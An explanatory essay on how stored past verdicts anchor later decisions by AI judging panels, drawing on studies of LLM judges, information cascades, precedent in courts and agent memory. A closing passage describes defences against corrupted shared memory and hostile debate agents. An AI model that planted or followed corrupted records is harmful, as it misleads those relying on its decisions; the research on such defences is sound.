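Anchoring occurs when an earlier number or verdict influences a later judgment more than its value as evidence justifies. The best-known demonstration is in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974). A wheel of fortune stopped at either 10 or 65, and participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number. They then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among participants who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to people starting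 from the number in front of them and adjusting too little.

Legal training does not prevent this. In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack gave junior lawyers the file of a woman caught shoplifting for the twelfth time. Each lawyer set the prosecutor's demand, in months, by throwing dice that were loaded to give either three or nine. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006), a review of this research, reports that 79% of the lawyers called the demand irrelevant to their decision. Those who threw a nine still gave longer sentences than those who threw a three. Practicing judges and prosecutors, with an average of 13 years' experience, showed the same effect when the researchers told them the demand was random.

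In an earlier experiment, described by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack in *Anchoring effect*, judges who considered a sentencing demand of 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer than judges who considered one of 12 months. About a third of the 22-month difference between the demands reappeared in the sentences, even though the demands came from a computer science student. In *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie found similar effects of misleading numbers in studies of more than 600 trial judges in three countries.

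The dice matter because a real prosecutor's demand may contain information about the case, and a judge who gives it some weight isn't making a mistake. A stored verdict is more like a real demand than a throw of the dice, so if a panel decides differently after reading one, that alone doesn't show anchoring.

### Three old cases beside a refund request

*Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the refund shop. A model read a policy, a customer's request and three past cases, then approved or denied the request. The researchers kept the request fixed and changed either the facts of the past cases or the decisions recorded for them.

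The experiment used paraphrases of nine public policies, including those of Best Buy and the online game store Steam, and 310 requests that could plausibly be approved or denied. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash decided each request four times without seeing past cases, and only the 65 requests that it approved at least once and denied at least once were kept. Each of these had six near-copies that changed one to five details, three of which deserved approval under the policy and three denial. A second set had 34 requests to invented shops and insurers.

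In one request, a customer asks for a refund on a cooperative game because an update removed its online mode. The customer bought the game nine days earlier and has played it for three hours. The policy guarantees refunds within 14 days and under two hours of play, and leaves other requests to the reviewer's discretion. Without past cases in the prompt, DeepSeek approved the request in one of six tries. When the prompt included three nearly identical past cases marked "DENY", it never approved the request. When the researchers changed the three marks to "APPROVE", it approved the request in all six tries and cited "similar past cases" in one explanation. But the policy in the same prompt plainly ruled out refunds in two of those three past cases.

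The table shows how many percentage points approval rose when the three recorded decisions changed from DENY to APPROVE.

| Requests | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 under public policies | 41.7 | 32.7 | Not tested |
| 34 under invented policies | 53.7 | 31.2 | 30.9 |

Recorded decisions influenced Luna even on requests it otherwise decided consistently. Without past cases, it decided 45 of the 65 public-policy requests the same way in all six tries, but the recorded decisions still moved its approval rate on those 45 by 27 points. Letting DeepSeek reason before it answered reduced the effect from 55 to 38 points on the invented policies. Some of that reduction may come from DeepSeek's lower starting approval rate, which was 25% with reasoning and 54% without.

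### The facts push the other way

The facts of the old cases had the opposite effect. These are DeepSeek's approval rates under the public policies, where the rate without past cases was 55.1%.

| Decision recorded for the three past cases | Their facts support approval | Their facts support denial |
|---|---|---|
| APPROVE | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| DENY | 5.6% | 28.7% |

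When past cases were shown without their decisions, the approval rate was 26 points lower after cases that deserved approval than after cases that deserved denial. Luna had a similar gap of 21 points. A new request was also less likely to be approved when it followed three near-copies that a shop had correctly approved than when there were no past cases (top left figure).

Yao and colleagues suggest two explanations. The model may use the old cases to work out what the new request lacks. For example, three hours of play stands out when the three earlier customers played for less than two. Or strong cases may raise the standard regardless of what the new request lacks. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

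Either could be harmless if it corrected decisions that were too generous. To check, three people judged 40 of the requests from the policy alone and agreed on an answer for each, except one that they agreed had too little information to decide. If the facts were correcting the model, they should have lowered approval mainly on requests that people would deny. The drop was 24.6 points on the 19 requests that people approved and 23.3 points on the 20 that they denied. On the first group, the facts of approvable cases therefore moved the model away from the human answer. The samples are small, and the true difference between the groups could be as much as about 25 points in either direction. The people didn't see the past cases, so the comparison also doesn't show whether past decisions would have swayed them as much as they swayed the models.

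### Less similar cases

All of these past cases were near-copies of the request. In a further run, DeepSeek instead saw near-copies of a different request under the same policy. Changing their recorded decisions moved approval by 9 points, which is barely distinguishable from chance, compared with 43 points for the request's own near-copies in the same run. The effect of the facts fell only from 29 points to 22. Under the invented policies, clear-cut cases that weren't copies of the request moved approval by 15 to 23 points, so the pull of less similar cases varies.

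A good search looks for the most similar past case, which is also the one that influences the next decision most. Better retrieval would therefore make the supervisor's ruling on one late kettle more useful for deciding the next, but it would also make a wrong refusal more harmful.

The pull also depends on how open the question is. When DeepSeek always denied a request by itself, recorded decisions on near-copies of a different request made no difference. A small test with 24 requests is closer to the case of the shop's clause. Each request had a definite answer that took one step of arithmetic, such as counting days against a 14-day limit. DeepSeek was right 80% of the time without past cases, 94% with three correctly decided ones and 81% when those three were decided wrongly. Good records seemed to help and bad ones to do little damage, which would be encouraging, but the gap between 94%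 and 81% could be chance. A wrong precedent may also do more to reinforce a misreading of a clause than a miscount of days.

### Deciding old cases again before showing them

If a wrong record has this much influence, a system could check each record before using it. Yao and colleagues built a store of 468 past cases under the invented policies and deliberately made some of the recorded decisions wrong. A keyword search picked three cases for each new request. A separate call to DeepSeek or Claude Haiku 5.5 then decided those cases again from their facts, and the new decisions replaced the stored ones before DeepSeek saw them. In two cheaper versions, the checking model first decided all three cases in one call and then rechecked only some of them.

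The table shows results when a quarter of the stored decisions were wrong. Each figure is how many points DeepSeek's decisions moved toward those errors, compared with when the whole store was correct. The errors were either spread at random or placed on the cases that searches ranked highest.

| What DeepSeek saw | Random errors | Errors on top-ranked cases |
|---|---|---|
| Stored decisions | 18.3 | 40.2 |
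| Stored decisions, with an instruction to work each one out again | 10.8 | 39.2 |
| Stored decisions, majority of four answers | 17.6 | 43.1 |
| Facts only | 2.9 | 16.7 |
| Decisions made again by a checking model | −2.0 to 5.9 | 4.9 to 9.8 |
| No past cases | 7.8 | 18.6 |

(The last row isn't zero because correct decisions also pull. Without past cases, that pull disappears, and DeepSeek's answers drift back.)

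Checking removed most of the influence of the wrong decisions. Taking a majority of four answers did not help, because all four came from a model that had read the same wrong records. Telling DeepSeek to reconsider the old decisions while it could still see them had little effect when the errors were on the top-ranked cases.

The researchers had planned to judge the method by a stricter measure that also counts the pull of the checking model's own mistakes. On that measure, the shift fell from 15.7 points to between 7.8 and 10.8, a cut of 31% to 50%. Their goal was 70%, and each estimate is uncertain enough that there may have been no cut at all. Checking therefore replaces one set of errors with another, which is worthwhile if the checking model makes fewer.

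It probably did in this test, because the store contained only cases that DeepSeek had already decided as intended twice in a row, or cases whose answer followed from one rule. The refund shop's models misread the clause 70% of the time, so if one of them decided the kettle case again, it would usually replace the supervisor's correct ruling with a refusal. The shop could have a model recheck only the panel's verdicts and leave the supervisor's rulings alone, but it would have to record who made each decision.

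Even the store with random errors helped somewhat. On 44 other requests with definite answers, DeepSeek made 125 of 132 decisions correctly with that store and 118 with no past cases.

### An earlier score for the same item

When a customer appeals, the reviewer may see an earlier verdict on the same case. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, studied this with AI judges that scored 20 short texts from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4. In some prompts, the researchers described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score. They had picked that score at random from below the pass mark, so it contained no information about the text, but they didn't tell the judges this.

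In more than 185,000 valid responses, seven of the eight models gave texts lower scores when they saw the earlier score. The average drop ranged from 0.03 points for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The pass rate fell by 22 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 14 for GPT-4.1.

On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's probability of giving a 5 fell from 93% to almost zero when it saw an earlier failing score, and it made little difference whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9. This differs somewhat from the wheel of fortune experiment, where a higher number led to higher estimates. The model may have been reacting to the earlier failure itself. All the earlier scores were failing ones, so the study didn't test whether a high score would raise the next one.

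A second experiment used 441 marketing messages that people had sorted into three categories for a compliance system. An older model had put 222 of them in the wrong category. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of these when it judged them afresh, but only 25 when it also saw the old wrong label, a 48% drop. For the other 219 messages, which the older model had categorized correctly, the researchers made up a wrong label. GPT-4.1 judged 167 of these correctly without the label, but switched to the wrong label on 17 of those 167 (10.18%) when it saw it.

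Kapetanovic and colleagues also tried two changes to the prompt. In one, they asked the model to reason step by step, and in the other, they warned it to disregard earlier scores and labels.

| Prompt | Errors corrected without the old label | Errors corrected with it | Correct judgments that switched to the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21.6% | 11.3% | 10.2% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 36.9% | 22.5% | 13.4% |
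| Warning | 29.7% | 22.5% | 4.3% |

The warning and the step-by-step reasoning prompt both helped GPT-4.1 find more errors, but the old label still reduced the number it found. The warning protected correct judgments fairly well. Neither prompt reduced the total effect on numerical scores. In a test on one summary, GPT-4.1's score fell by 0.43 points with the standard prompt, 0.46 with the warning and 0.63 with step-by-step reasoning. A warning is easy to try, but an organization should test it on its own cases before relying on it.

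These judges date from 2025 or earlier, and it is unclear how far the results apply to stronger models. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, reviews conflicting findings. Two studies found less anchoring in models that reason before answering, while a third found that anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models.

One remedy for appeals doesn't depend on the model. The refund shop can give the reviewing panel the customer's request without the first verdict, and compare the two verdicts only after the panel has decided. The reviewers can then read the original reasons, which may contain something they missed.

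### Earlier answers in the same conversation

A model can also see its past verdicts when a developer saves money by sending many items through one conversation instead of starting a new one for each. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) tested how this affects yes-or-no judgments of computer code, forum comments and meals. Twelve models judged 63 items, both in a fresh conversation and after 5 to 50 earlier questions with their answers. These answers were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly split.

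The earlier answers changed a model's usual verdict in 15.3% of the combinations tested. The share was 29% for verdicts on whether code was ready for use and 6% for verdicts on meals. The effect was about twice as strong on items that a model had been unsure about. Five earlier answers had as much effect as 50, and their position in the conversation made no difference in a test with two models.

The average shift was about five percentage points. Temkit's description of it as a move towards "no" is doubtful, because under the paper's formula the reported scores would mean a move towards "yes", and when Temkit measured two models' probabilities directly, every kind of history made "yes" more likely. The count of changed verdicts doesn't depend on the direction. But the earlier answers were all correct, and the study didn't measure accuracy, so some changes may have been improvements.

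Temkit recommends starting a new conversation for each item when mistakes would have serious consequences. In the refund shop, the panel would then see an old case only if somebody chose to include it, even if that case had arrived earlier the same morning.

### Where past decisions guide better than rules

A strong pull toward past decisions is useful if those decisions are good. In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2023) compared past decisions with written rules as a guide to two kinds of judgment: whether moderators of a Reddit forum would keep or remove a comment, and how toxic a particular group of people would find a post, on a scale of 1 to 5. They recruited 35 Reddit users and 60 people from a survey platform, and also tested a version of GPT-4 Turbo.

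With written rules, the decider read the forum's guidelines or the rating instructions before deciding. With past decisions, a program found the 15 most similar old cases, and the decider marked which were true precedents for the new one. The program then derived the verdict from the marked cases, so the precedents were binding. The table shows the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, from using past decisions instead of written rules.

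| Whose judgment the decider had to match | People | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Coronavirus forum | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Video games forum | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| Forum on personal conflicts | 3.3 (could be chance) | 10.6 (could be chance) |
| People who often see toxic posts | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| People who often see them and have been targets | 19.1 | 20.8 |

The human deciders also gave their own verdict after reading the old cases, without having to follow them. In the four groups with clear gains, these free verdicts were not detectably more accurate than verdicts based on rules. Accuracy rose only when the program applied the precedents. The exception was the forum on personal conflicts, where free verdicts were 20 points more accurate than those based on rules.

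In the refund experiments, by contrast, the models followed the old cases even though nothing required them to. The tasks differ too much for a firm comparison between people and models, but the results suggest that an AI panel may need less encouragement than a human committee to follow precedent, and more protection from bad precedent.

The human results come from few cases, and those for the coronavirus forum come from a single batch of ten comments. Chen and Zhang also treat every past decision as correct, which is reasonable for their question because a forum's moderators define what the forum allows, so a decider who copies them closely is right by definition. In the refund shop, however, the terms determine which refusals are right, even after a panel has refused 39 late kettles.

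### How much weight a past verdict deserves

The influence of a past verdict is a problem only when the verdict is wrong or irrelevant to the new case. But a panel has to decide how closely to follow a record before it knows whether the record is right.

The model that favors counting the 30 days from purchase by 7 to 3 now reads a ruling for delivery by the supervisor, who is right 95% of the time on such questions. That ruling is 19 times as likely if the days run from delivery, so the odds of purchase against delivery should become 7 to 57, which gives delivery, the correct reading, an 89% probability. The shop wants its records to cause shifts this large.

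Now suppose that the stored verdict is a refusal by an earlier panel of the same three models. Those models read the same clause with the same leaning, so their refusal adds almost no new evidence, and the odds for the wrong reading should stay close to 7 to 3. But the panel is right about 93% of the time across all its requests. A model that gave this refusal the same 93% trust would multiply the odds for the wrong reading by 14, to 98 to 3, which raises its probability from 70% to 97%. Nearly all of that rise is anchoring, even though the model has used an accurate figure for the panel's overall reliability.

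The source of a recorded verdict therefore matters as much as the verdict. The panel already decides 97.2% of ordinary requests correctly, so following a record helps there only if the record is more accurate than that, and the panel's own unchecked verdicts are not. On the misread clause, almost any ruling from outside the panel would be more accurate than the panel's own.

Some requests have no single right answer. If the terms let the shop pay late requests at its discretion, two customers in the same situation should get the same decision, and following the earlier decision is fair to both. The Steam request was of this kind. The model's behavior there was worrying because it followed approvals that the policy forbade.

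The shop can test how well its panel distinguishes good records from bad ones. It would show the panel requests with known answers, each with a correct ruling and then with a wrong one, as in the arithmetic test. It could also show the same ruling twice, once as the supervisor's and once as a guess by an unknown person. Jhang uses a similar design for numbers, presenting the same figure as coming from either a random generator or a reliable source. If the panel's verdicts move equally far whether the ruling is presented as the supervisor's or as a guess, the ruling's source isn't affecting them, and the shop should keep unchecked verdicts out of its prompts.

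## How a wrong precedent becomes entrenched and how it is undone

A wrong verdict becomes entrenched when it survives because later verdicts copy it. A panel that follows a wrong verdict adds another to the file, so the next panel finds two. This can happen without anchoring or careless readers. In 1992, the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed that a mistake can become permanent even if everyone reasons perfectly. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews their model and the research that followed.

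### How two verdicts can settle all the rest

Suppose customers keep returning the same model of kettle with a cracked lid. Either the lids have a manufacturing fault and the shop owes refunds, or customers are dropping the kettles and it owes none. The same explanation holds for every customer, and at the start both are equally likely. Panels take turns deciding one refund request each. Each panel sees its own customer's photographs, which point to the right explanation 70% of the time, and the earlier verdicts, but not the earlier photographs.

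The first panel follows its photographs, so the second panel can infer from the verdict what they showed. If the second panel's photographs support that verdict, it decides the same way. If they contradict it, the evidence is evenly balanced, and we can assume the second panel follows its own photographs.

Suppose that the first two panels both refuse. The third panel knows that two sets of photographs pointed to dropping. Even if its own photographs point to a fault, the evidence is two to one, so it refuses. Because it would have refused either way, the fourth panel can't tell from the verdict what the third panel's photographs showed. The fourth panel is therefore in the same position as the third and also refuses, as does every panel after it. Economists call this an information cascade, in which each decision-maker has good reason to ignore its own evidence. If the first two verdicts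 differ, they cancel out and the third panel relies on its own photographs.

The first two verdicts are both right 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both wrong 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). They match 58% of the time, and a mismatch restarts the process, so 15.5% of cascades are wrong (0.09 ÷ 0.58). After ten verdicts, 1.3% of sequences would still have no cascade.

Panels deciding alone would be wrong 30% of the time, or make about 15 mistakes over 50 requests in a typical shop. Copying nearly halves the average, to about 8, but hardly any shop is close to that number. In 84.5% of shops the panels average less than one mistake, and in the other 15.5% they get about 49 of the 50 requests wrong.

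The result depends on how panels break ties. If they toss a coin when the evidence is even, the share of wrong cascades rises to 24.7%, because the second refusal may reflect only the coin toss. Later panels benefit when earlier ones stick to their own evidence, so some overconfidence can make a group more accurate, as Bikhchandani and colleagues note.

A first panel with slightly better evidence can do harm. If everyone knows that its evidence is right 71% of the time, every later panel will follow it whatever its own photographs show, and the error rate will stay at 29%. By the same reasoning, investigating the first case more carefully improves later verdicts only if the investigation is right more than 84.5% of the time. Judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in reverse order of seniority so that senior judges could not sway the rest. Similarly, a mixed panel could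 let its weakest model answer first, although this order isn't always best.

### Recording the evidence as well as the verdict

The trap exists because the file contains verdicts but no photographs. If each record includes the photographs, the fourth panel can still use the third panel's evidence, even when the third panel's verdict went against that evidence. The table shows how often each panel would be wrong.

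| Panel | Deciding alone | Seeing earlier verdicts | Seeing earlier evidence too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 3rd | 30.0% | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| 5th | 30.0% | 18.1% | 16.3% |
| 11th | 30.0% | 15.7% | 7.8% |
| 21st | 30.0% | 15.5% | 2.6% |

The evidence also has to stay in the file. Suppose that, to save space, each panel sees every earlier verdict but only the photographs from the previous case. There is a 2.7% chance that the first three sets of photographs all mislead, and if they do, the wrong verdict is still permanent.

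Reasons written by a model are less dependable evidence than photographs. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, describes agents that pass assessments of applications along a chain. When one agent wrote a hedged phrase such as "slightly elevated but acceptable", later agents often treated it as a warning, and denial rates were 23% higher than with neutral wording of the same data. A record should therefore contain the facts as well as a panel's description of them.

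A recorded split vote carries some of the same information in much less space. Suppose that the three members of a panel each see different evidence that is right 70% of the time, and vote before they talk. A 3–0 refusal makes dropping 12.7 times as likely as a fault. A 2–1 refusal makes it only 2.3 times as likely, the same as one member's evidence alone. If the record shows only "refused", readers can't tell which vote occurred, and dropping is 3.6 times as likely as a fault.

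If the next panel votes 2–1 to pay, it should still follow an earlier refusal recorded without its vote count, because that refusal favors not paying by odds of 3.6 to 1, while the panel's own vote favors paying by only 2.3 to 1. If the panel could see that the earlier vote was also 2–1, it would know that the evidence was even and could ask for more. About 63% of first verdicts would be splits, so recording the vote count would often matter.

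Hiding the vote count can sometimes help, because it makes a supervisor rely more on their own judgment. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite work by Arya, Glover and Mittendorf in which this happens when the supervisor can't tell a 3–0 vote from a 2–1 vote. With the figures above, a supervisor who is right 85% of the time should defer to a 3–0 vote but not to a refusal reported without the count. When the supervisor doesn't defer, their ruling gives later readers new information. A shop could get the benefits of both hiding and disclosing the count by showing it to the supervisor only after the ruling.

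### How well the model fits AI panels

*Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024) proves that idealized agents that are modeled on language models and reason in roughly this way eventually ignore their private observations and all take the same action. Actual language models, however, often choose their answers partly at random.

*A Bayesian model of information cascades* (2021) finds that randomness can prevent a cascade when agents choose each option with a probability that depends on how likely it seems to be right. In the kettle example, a panel that chose this way, after reading two refusals and seeing photographs that suggest a fault, would put the chance of a fault at 30% and pay 30% of the time. If the photographs instead suggested that the kettle had been dropped, the panel would pay only 7% of the time. An occasional payment would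 therefore still give later panels some evidence of a fault, but panels would make more mistakes on single requests. Graders as stable as those that Rao and Callison-Burch tested would have little of this randomness.

The position paper reports that cascades were stronger among larger models. Small models agreed with one another about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors, while models with at least 70 billion parameters agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected under 0.1%. Agreement alone could mean that the larger models read the applications the same way without copying. It is more worrying that they corrected almost no errors, because this suggests that a later agent would not catch the first one's mistake.

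The model's optimistic conclusion about evidence depends on each new piece being right more often than wrong. On the refund clause, a panel of three is right only 21.6% of the time. If later panels trusted such verdicts as they trust the photographs, the cascade would be wrong about 93% of the time. Recording every panel's reading of the clause wouldn't help, because each new reading would probably support the same mistake.

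In theory, cascades are also fragile. A rational panel knows that a file of 200 refusals may rest on two sets of photographs. One new piece of public evidence against the refusals, no better than a single customer's photographs, would be enough to make the next panel consult its own photographs. Real readers may instead treat the 200 refusals as independent findings, a mistake economists call persuasion bias. Language models make the same mistake in Estornell and Liu's account of debate. Temkit found that 50 earlier answers influenced models no more than five did, which suggests that this influence may stop growing early, but five copied refusals could still outweigh the new evidence.

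### Cascades in courts

Courts have the same problem when they decide similar cases one after another. *Stampede to Judgment* (Daughety and Reinganum, 1999) models US appeals courts that each have private information about how the Supreme Court would interpret a law and can see what other appeals courts have decided. Those decisions don't bind a court, but it may find them persuasive, and over time the courts rely more on one another and less on their own information. In a real case the paper uses as an example, six appeals courts upheld a provision that the Supreme Court later found unconstitutional.

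If each court were right 70% of the time and decided independently, the chance that the first six would all be wrong is 0.07%. In the cascade model it is 9%, because two wrong decisions are enough to make the later courts follow. A shared misreading can also produce six wrong verdicts. If each court instead had a 70% chance of misreading the law, six independent courts would all be wrong about 12% of the time. Identical verdicts alone are therefore not enough to tell whether the courts copied or shared a misreading. The remedy depends on which happened, because a court that copied needs to look at its own evidence, while a court that shares the misreading needs outside correction.

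Errors that lower courts agree on also tend to escape review. The Supreme Court decided only 68 argued cases in each of its 2023 and 2024 terms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026), and it rarely reviews questions on which the lower courts agree, according to Daughety and Reinganum. So although the cascade is fragile in principle, the review that could break it is rare.

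The legal scholar Eric Talley replied that cascades in courts require very restrictive conditions, partly because judges publish written opinions. An opinion lets later courts weigh the reasoning for themselves, much as the photographs do in the kettle example. This protection works only if later judges read the opinions closely instead of just counting how many earlier courts ruled each way.

### When changing a precedent improves the law

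Judges have two main ways to escape a bad precedent. They can overrule it, replacing the old rule with a new one, or distinguish it, keeping the old rule for some circumstances and setting a different one for the rest. A refund panel would distinguish a precedent if it accepted that the 30-day refund period runs from delivery but decided that an order delivered in two parcels needs its own rule.

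Gennaioli and Shleifer (2007), in *Overruling and the instability of law*, analyze overruling with a simple case in which a dog bites someone. Courts hold the owner liable if the dog's aggressiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1, is above a threshold. Some judges favor owners, some favor victims and some are neutral. Changing the threshold costs a judge effort, k, so a judge overrules only when:

(existing threshold − preferred threshold)² ≥ 2k

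Suppose that 0.5 is best for society and that neutral judges prefer it, while the other two groups prefer 0.8 and 0.2.

| Effort cost k | Smallest gap that leads to overruling | What happens to the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.63 | The first rule lasts forever, good or bad |
| 0.10 | 0.45 | It swings between 0.2 and 0.8, unless it started at 0.5 |
| 0.04 | 0.28 | It moves among all three thresholds |

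None of these burdens guarantees the best rule. Overruling leads to that rule only if neutral judges are more willing to overrule than biased ones and the judges' views are not too far apart.

Distinguishing a precedent is more promising than overruling it. *The evolution of common law* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2007) shows that judges with personal agendas still improve the law on average when they distinguish precedents, and that a diversity of views makes the law more precise. A judge who distinguishes a precedent has to point to a relevant fact that the old rule ignored, and that fact stays in the law even if the judge's motive was partisan. These results are theoretical, although the overruling model fits evidence that US Supreme Court justices tend to overrule precedents they dislike.

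An AI panel could reproduce the swings if two models with different leanings could both rewrite its records. Making the records harder to change would stop the swings, but it would also make a bad first rule harder to correct. The refund shop can avoid this tradeoff on its 30-day clause, because the clause has a correct reading and the supervisor usually knows it. The shop could let panels propose distinctions and reserve overruling for the supervisor.

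Judges don't always use their power to distinguish a precedent. Devins and Klein's *The Vanishing Common Law Judge?* examines eighty years of citations and finds that US trial judges now rarely distinguish, limit or criticize higher courts' precedents, a dramatic change from earlier practice. An AI panel may need an explicit step for identifying how the new case differs from the old one.

### Agents that copy their own past answers

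*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experiment on AI systems. It tested single agents, not panels, on long sequences of tasks. One agent wrote code to answer questions about patient records (2,392 tasks), another planned a car's path (2,000) and a third identified attacks on networks of connected devices (1,200). Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini. Before each task, a program retrieved one to four similar past tasks and showed the agent what it had done in them.

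All versions started with the same 100 or 180 examples. What they stored afterwards made a large difference to their success rates.

| What the agent added to memory | Patient records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every answer | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Answers that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Answers that passed a check against the correct one | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

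An agent that stored everything did no better than one that stored nothing, and it did clearly worse on two of the three tasks. The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's answer resembled the stored answer, whether or not the stored answer was right. Xiong and colleagues found the same pattern with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

To measure how errors spread, the researchers repeated the driving test with the same retrieved cases but replaced the agent's stored answers with correct ones. When the agent stored everything, or everything a language model approved, the gap between the real memory and the corrected one widened over time. With the stricter check, the gap closed. In another test, the researchers put errors into the starting memory. Performance dropped quickly within 500 tasks, even though the agent added nothing new.

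They also tested two rules for deleting records. One removed a record if the agent had used it several times and had done badly on those tasks. The other removed records that the agent seldom retrieved. The table shows the change in success, in percentage points, compared with selective storage without deletion. The same judge decided what to store and whether the agent had done well.

| Records deleted | Judge | Patient records | Driving | Network attacks |
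|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor history | Correct answers | +3.8 | +0.9 | +4.3 |
| Poor history | Language model | +0.7 | −3.0 | −7.6 |
| Seldom used | Correct answers | +0.2 | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| Seldom used | Language model | −1.1 | −0.7 | −1.1 |

Deleting records with a poor history helped when feedback was reliable, although the gain in driving was only about 17 cases in 2,000. When a language model was the judge, deletion left the network agent with about 90 fewer correct answers out of 1,200, because the judge sometimes had the agent delete useful records. The refund shop should therefore not let the panel's own models decide which precedents have failed.

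### Deciding before reading the record

A panel can avoid a cascade by committing to an answer before it sees the earlier verdicts. The theoretical case is strong. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe models of large networks in which a few people decide without seeing anyone else's choice. These "sacrificial lambs" give up the benefit of others' information, but even a very small share of them can lead most of the others to the right answer.

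If the shop withheld the record from one cracked-lid request in ten, 210 requests would produce 21 independent verdicts. The majority verdict would be wrong only 2.6% of the time, but withholding the record would cause about three extra mistakes among the 21 customers. The file would have to mark which verdicts were independent, since later panels couldn't otherwise tell them from verdicts copied from the record. Alternatively, every panel could answer once without the record and once with it, and the file could keep both answers. This would avoid the extra mistakes but require more computation.

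Researchers have tested parts of this remedy on AI systems. Hiding an old label helped GPT-4.1 find more errors, and in the refund experiment by Yao and colleagues, deciding old cases again removed most of the influence of planted errors. Neither experiment followed a long series of panels that read one another's verdicts, so the long-run benefit is still a prediction. The remedy would not help with the misread clause, because the independent verdicts would mostly be wrong too.

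### Attaching outcomes

An outcome signal can correct even a misreading that the whole panel shares, because it comes from outside the panel. This remedy has the best experimental support. Storing only correct answers, rather than every answer, made a difference of 26 percentage points for the patient-records agent and 18 for the driving agent. In R2-MAD, Jin and colleagues also mark each stored case as right or wrong. Both experiments had a known answer for every task, whereas the shop learns the outcome only when a customer appeals or the supervisor checks.

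A repeated error is easier to catch than an isolated one. Suppose the supervisor rechecks one verdict in ten at random and always recognizes a wrong refusal. A mistake that occurs once has a 90% chance of going unnoticed. A precedent that produces 20 wrong verdicts has a 12% chance (0.9²⁰), and one that produces 39 has a chance of under 2%. A modest number of random checks can therefore expose an entrenched error within weeks, but the error can recur unless the supervisor corrects the precedent as well as the single refund.

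A precedent can improve accuracy and still have a low success rate. Suppose the supervisor's ruling on the clause raises the panel's accuracy from 22% to only 45%, because the panel still ignores it about half the time. A rule that deletes any record with less than 50% success would remove the ruling even though it had roughly doubled accuracy. The shop should compare similar requests with and without the record before it attributes errors to the record.

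### Expiry dates

Old verdicts deserve less weight if the right answer can change. Suppose the correct explanation in the kettle example has a 1% chance of switching each week, perhaps because the manufacturer redesigns the lid or the packaging. Two matching verdicts start out 84.5% likely to be right. After about 27 weeks this falls to 70%, which makes them no more reliable than one customer's new photographs, and panels should go back to their own evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a similar result by Moscarini, Ottaviani and Smith, in which cascades are only temporary if the world keeps changing but doesn't change too fast.

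No experiment described here gave precedents a fixed lifetime. The nearest evidence comes from Xiong and colleagues, who deleted seldom-used records, which shrank the memory by 60% to 85% and lowered scores by at most 1.5 points. When they grouped the tasks so that one kind followed another, the patient-records agent did better with both seldom-used and unsuccessful records removed than with only the unsuccessful ones removed.

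But disuse is a poor sign that a precedent is wrong. An entrenched error is by definition one that panels keep using, so a rule that deletes unused rulings would keep it and might delete a correct ruling that is rarely needed. If rulings expired by age, a correct ruling on the refund clause would expire too, and the panel would return to its misreading. The shop could instead send old rulings to the supervisor for renewal, and suspend all rulings on a clause as soon as its wording changes.

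### Overruling a record

After the supervisor reverses a precedent, the verdicts that copied it are still in the file. If the file contains 39 refusals and one reversal, a search may return three refusals and miss the reversal. Each record should therefore list the precedents that the panel read, so that when one is reversed, a program can find the later verdicts that may depend on it, withhold them from searches, and send them to someone who can correct the refunds.

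Cuadros and colleagues propose much of the necessary structure. Each record includes its author, its evidence, the person who approved it and the version it replaced. The system also keeps rejected proposals, so a later agent can see that an idea has already been refused. In one case, the system rejected a proposed version and accepted it after revision. This shows the procedure can work, but they did not compare the system's error rate with that of one without the procedure.

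### Controlling what enters the record

Checking each entry as it is written could stop an error before any panel copies it. Meng, Narvekar and colleagues (2026), in *EquiMem*, argue that using a language model for this check is risky, because it can share the mistakes of the models that wrote the entry. Their method treats each update to a debate's shared memory as a move in a game and doesn't assume that any agent is honest. It uses the existing memory, the agents' searches and the paths they take through the stored material to calculate how far to trust the update, without asking any model for an opinion.

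Meng and colleagues tested EquiMem with several debate systems and kinds of memory, and report that it consistently beats existing safeguards, even when some agents are hostile, with almost no overhead. That is more testing than most of these remedies have had. However, EquiMem draws all its evidence from inside the system, so it seems better suited to catching a single corrupted entry than a misreading that every member shares. Khan and colleagues' results for another design also suggest caution. Of the five memory mechanisms they tested against standards set in advance, only showing conflicting claims passed, and their filter on new entries failed.

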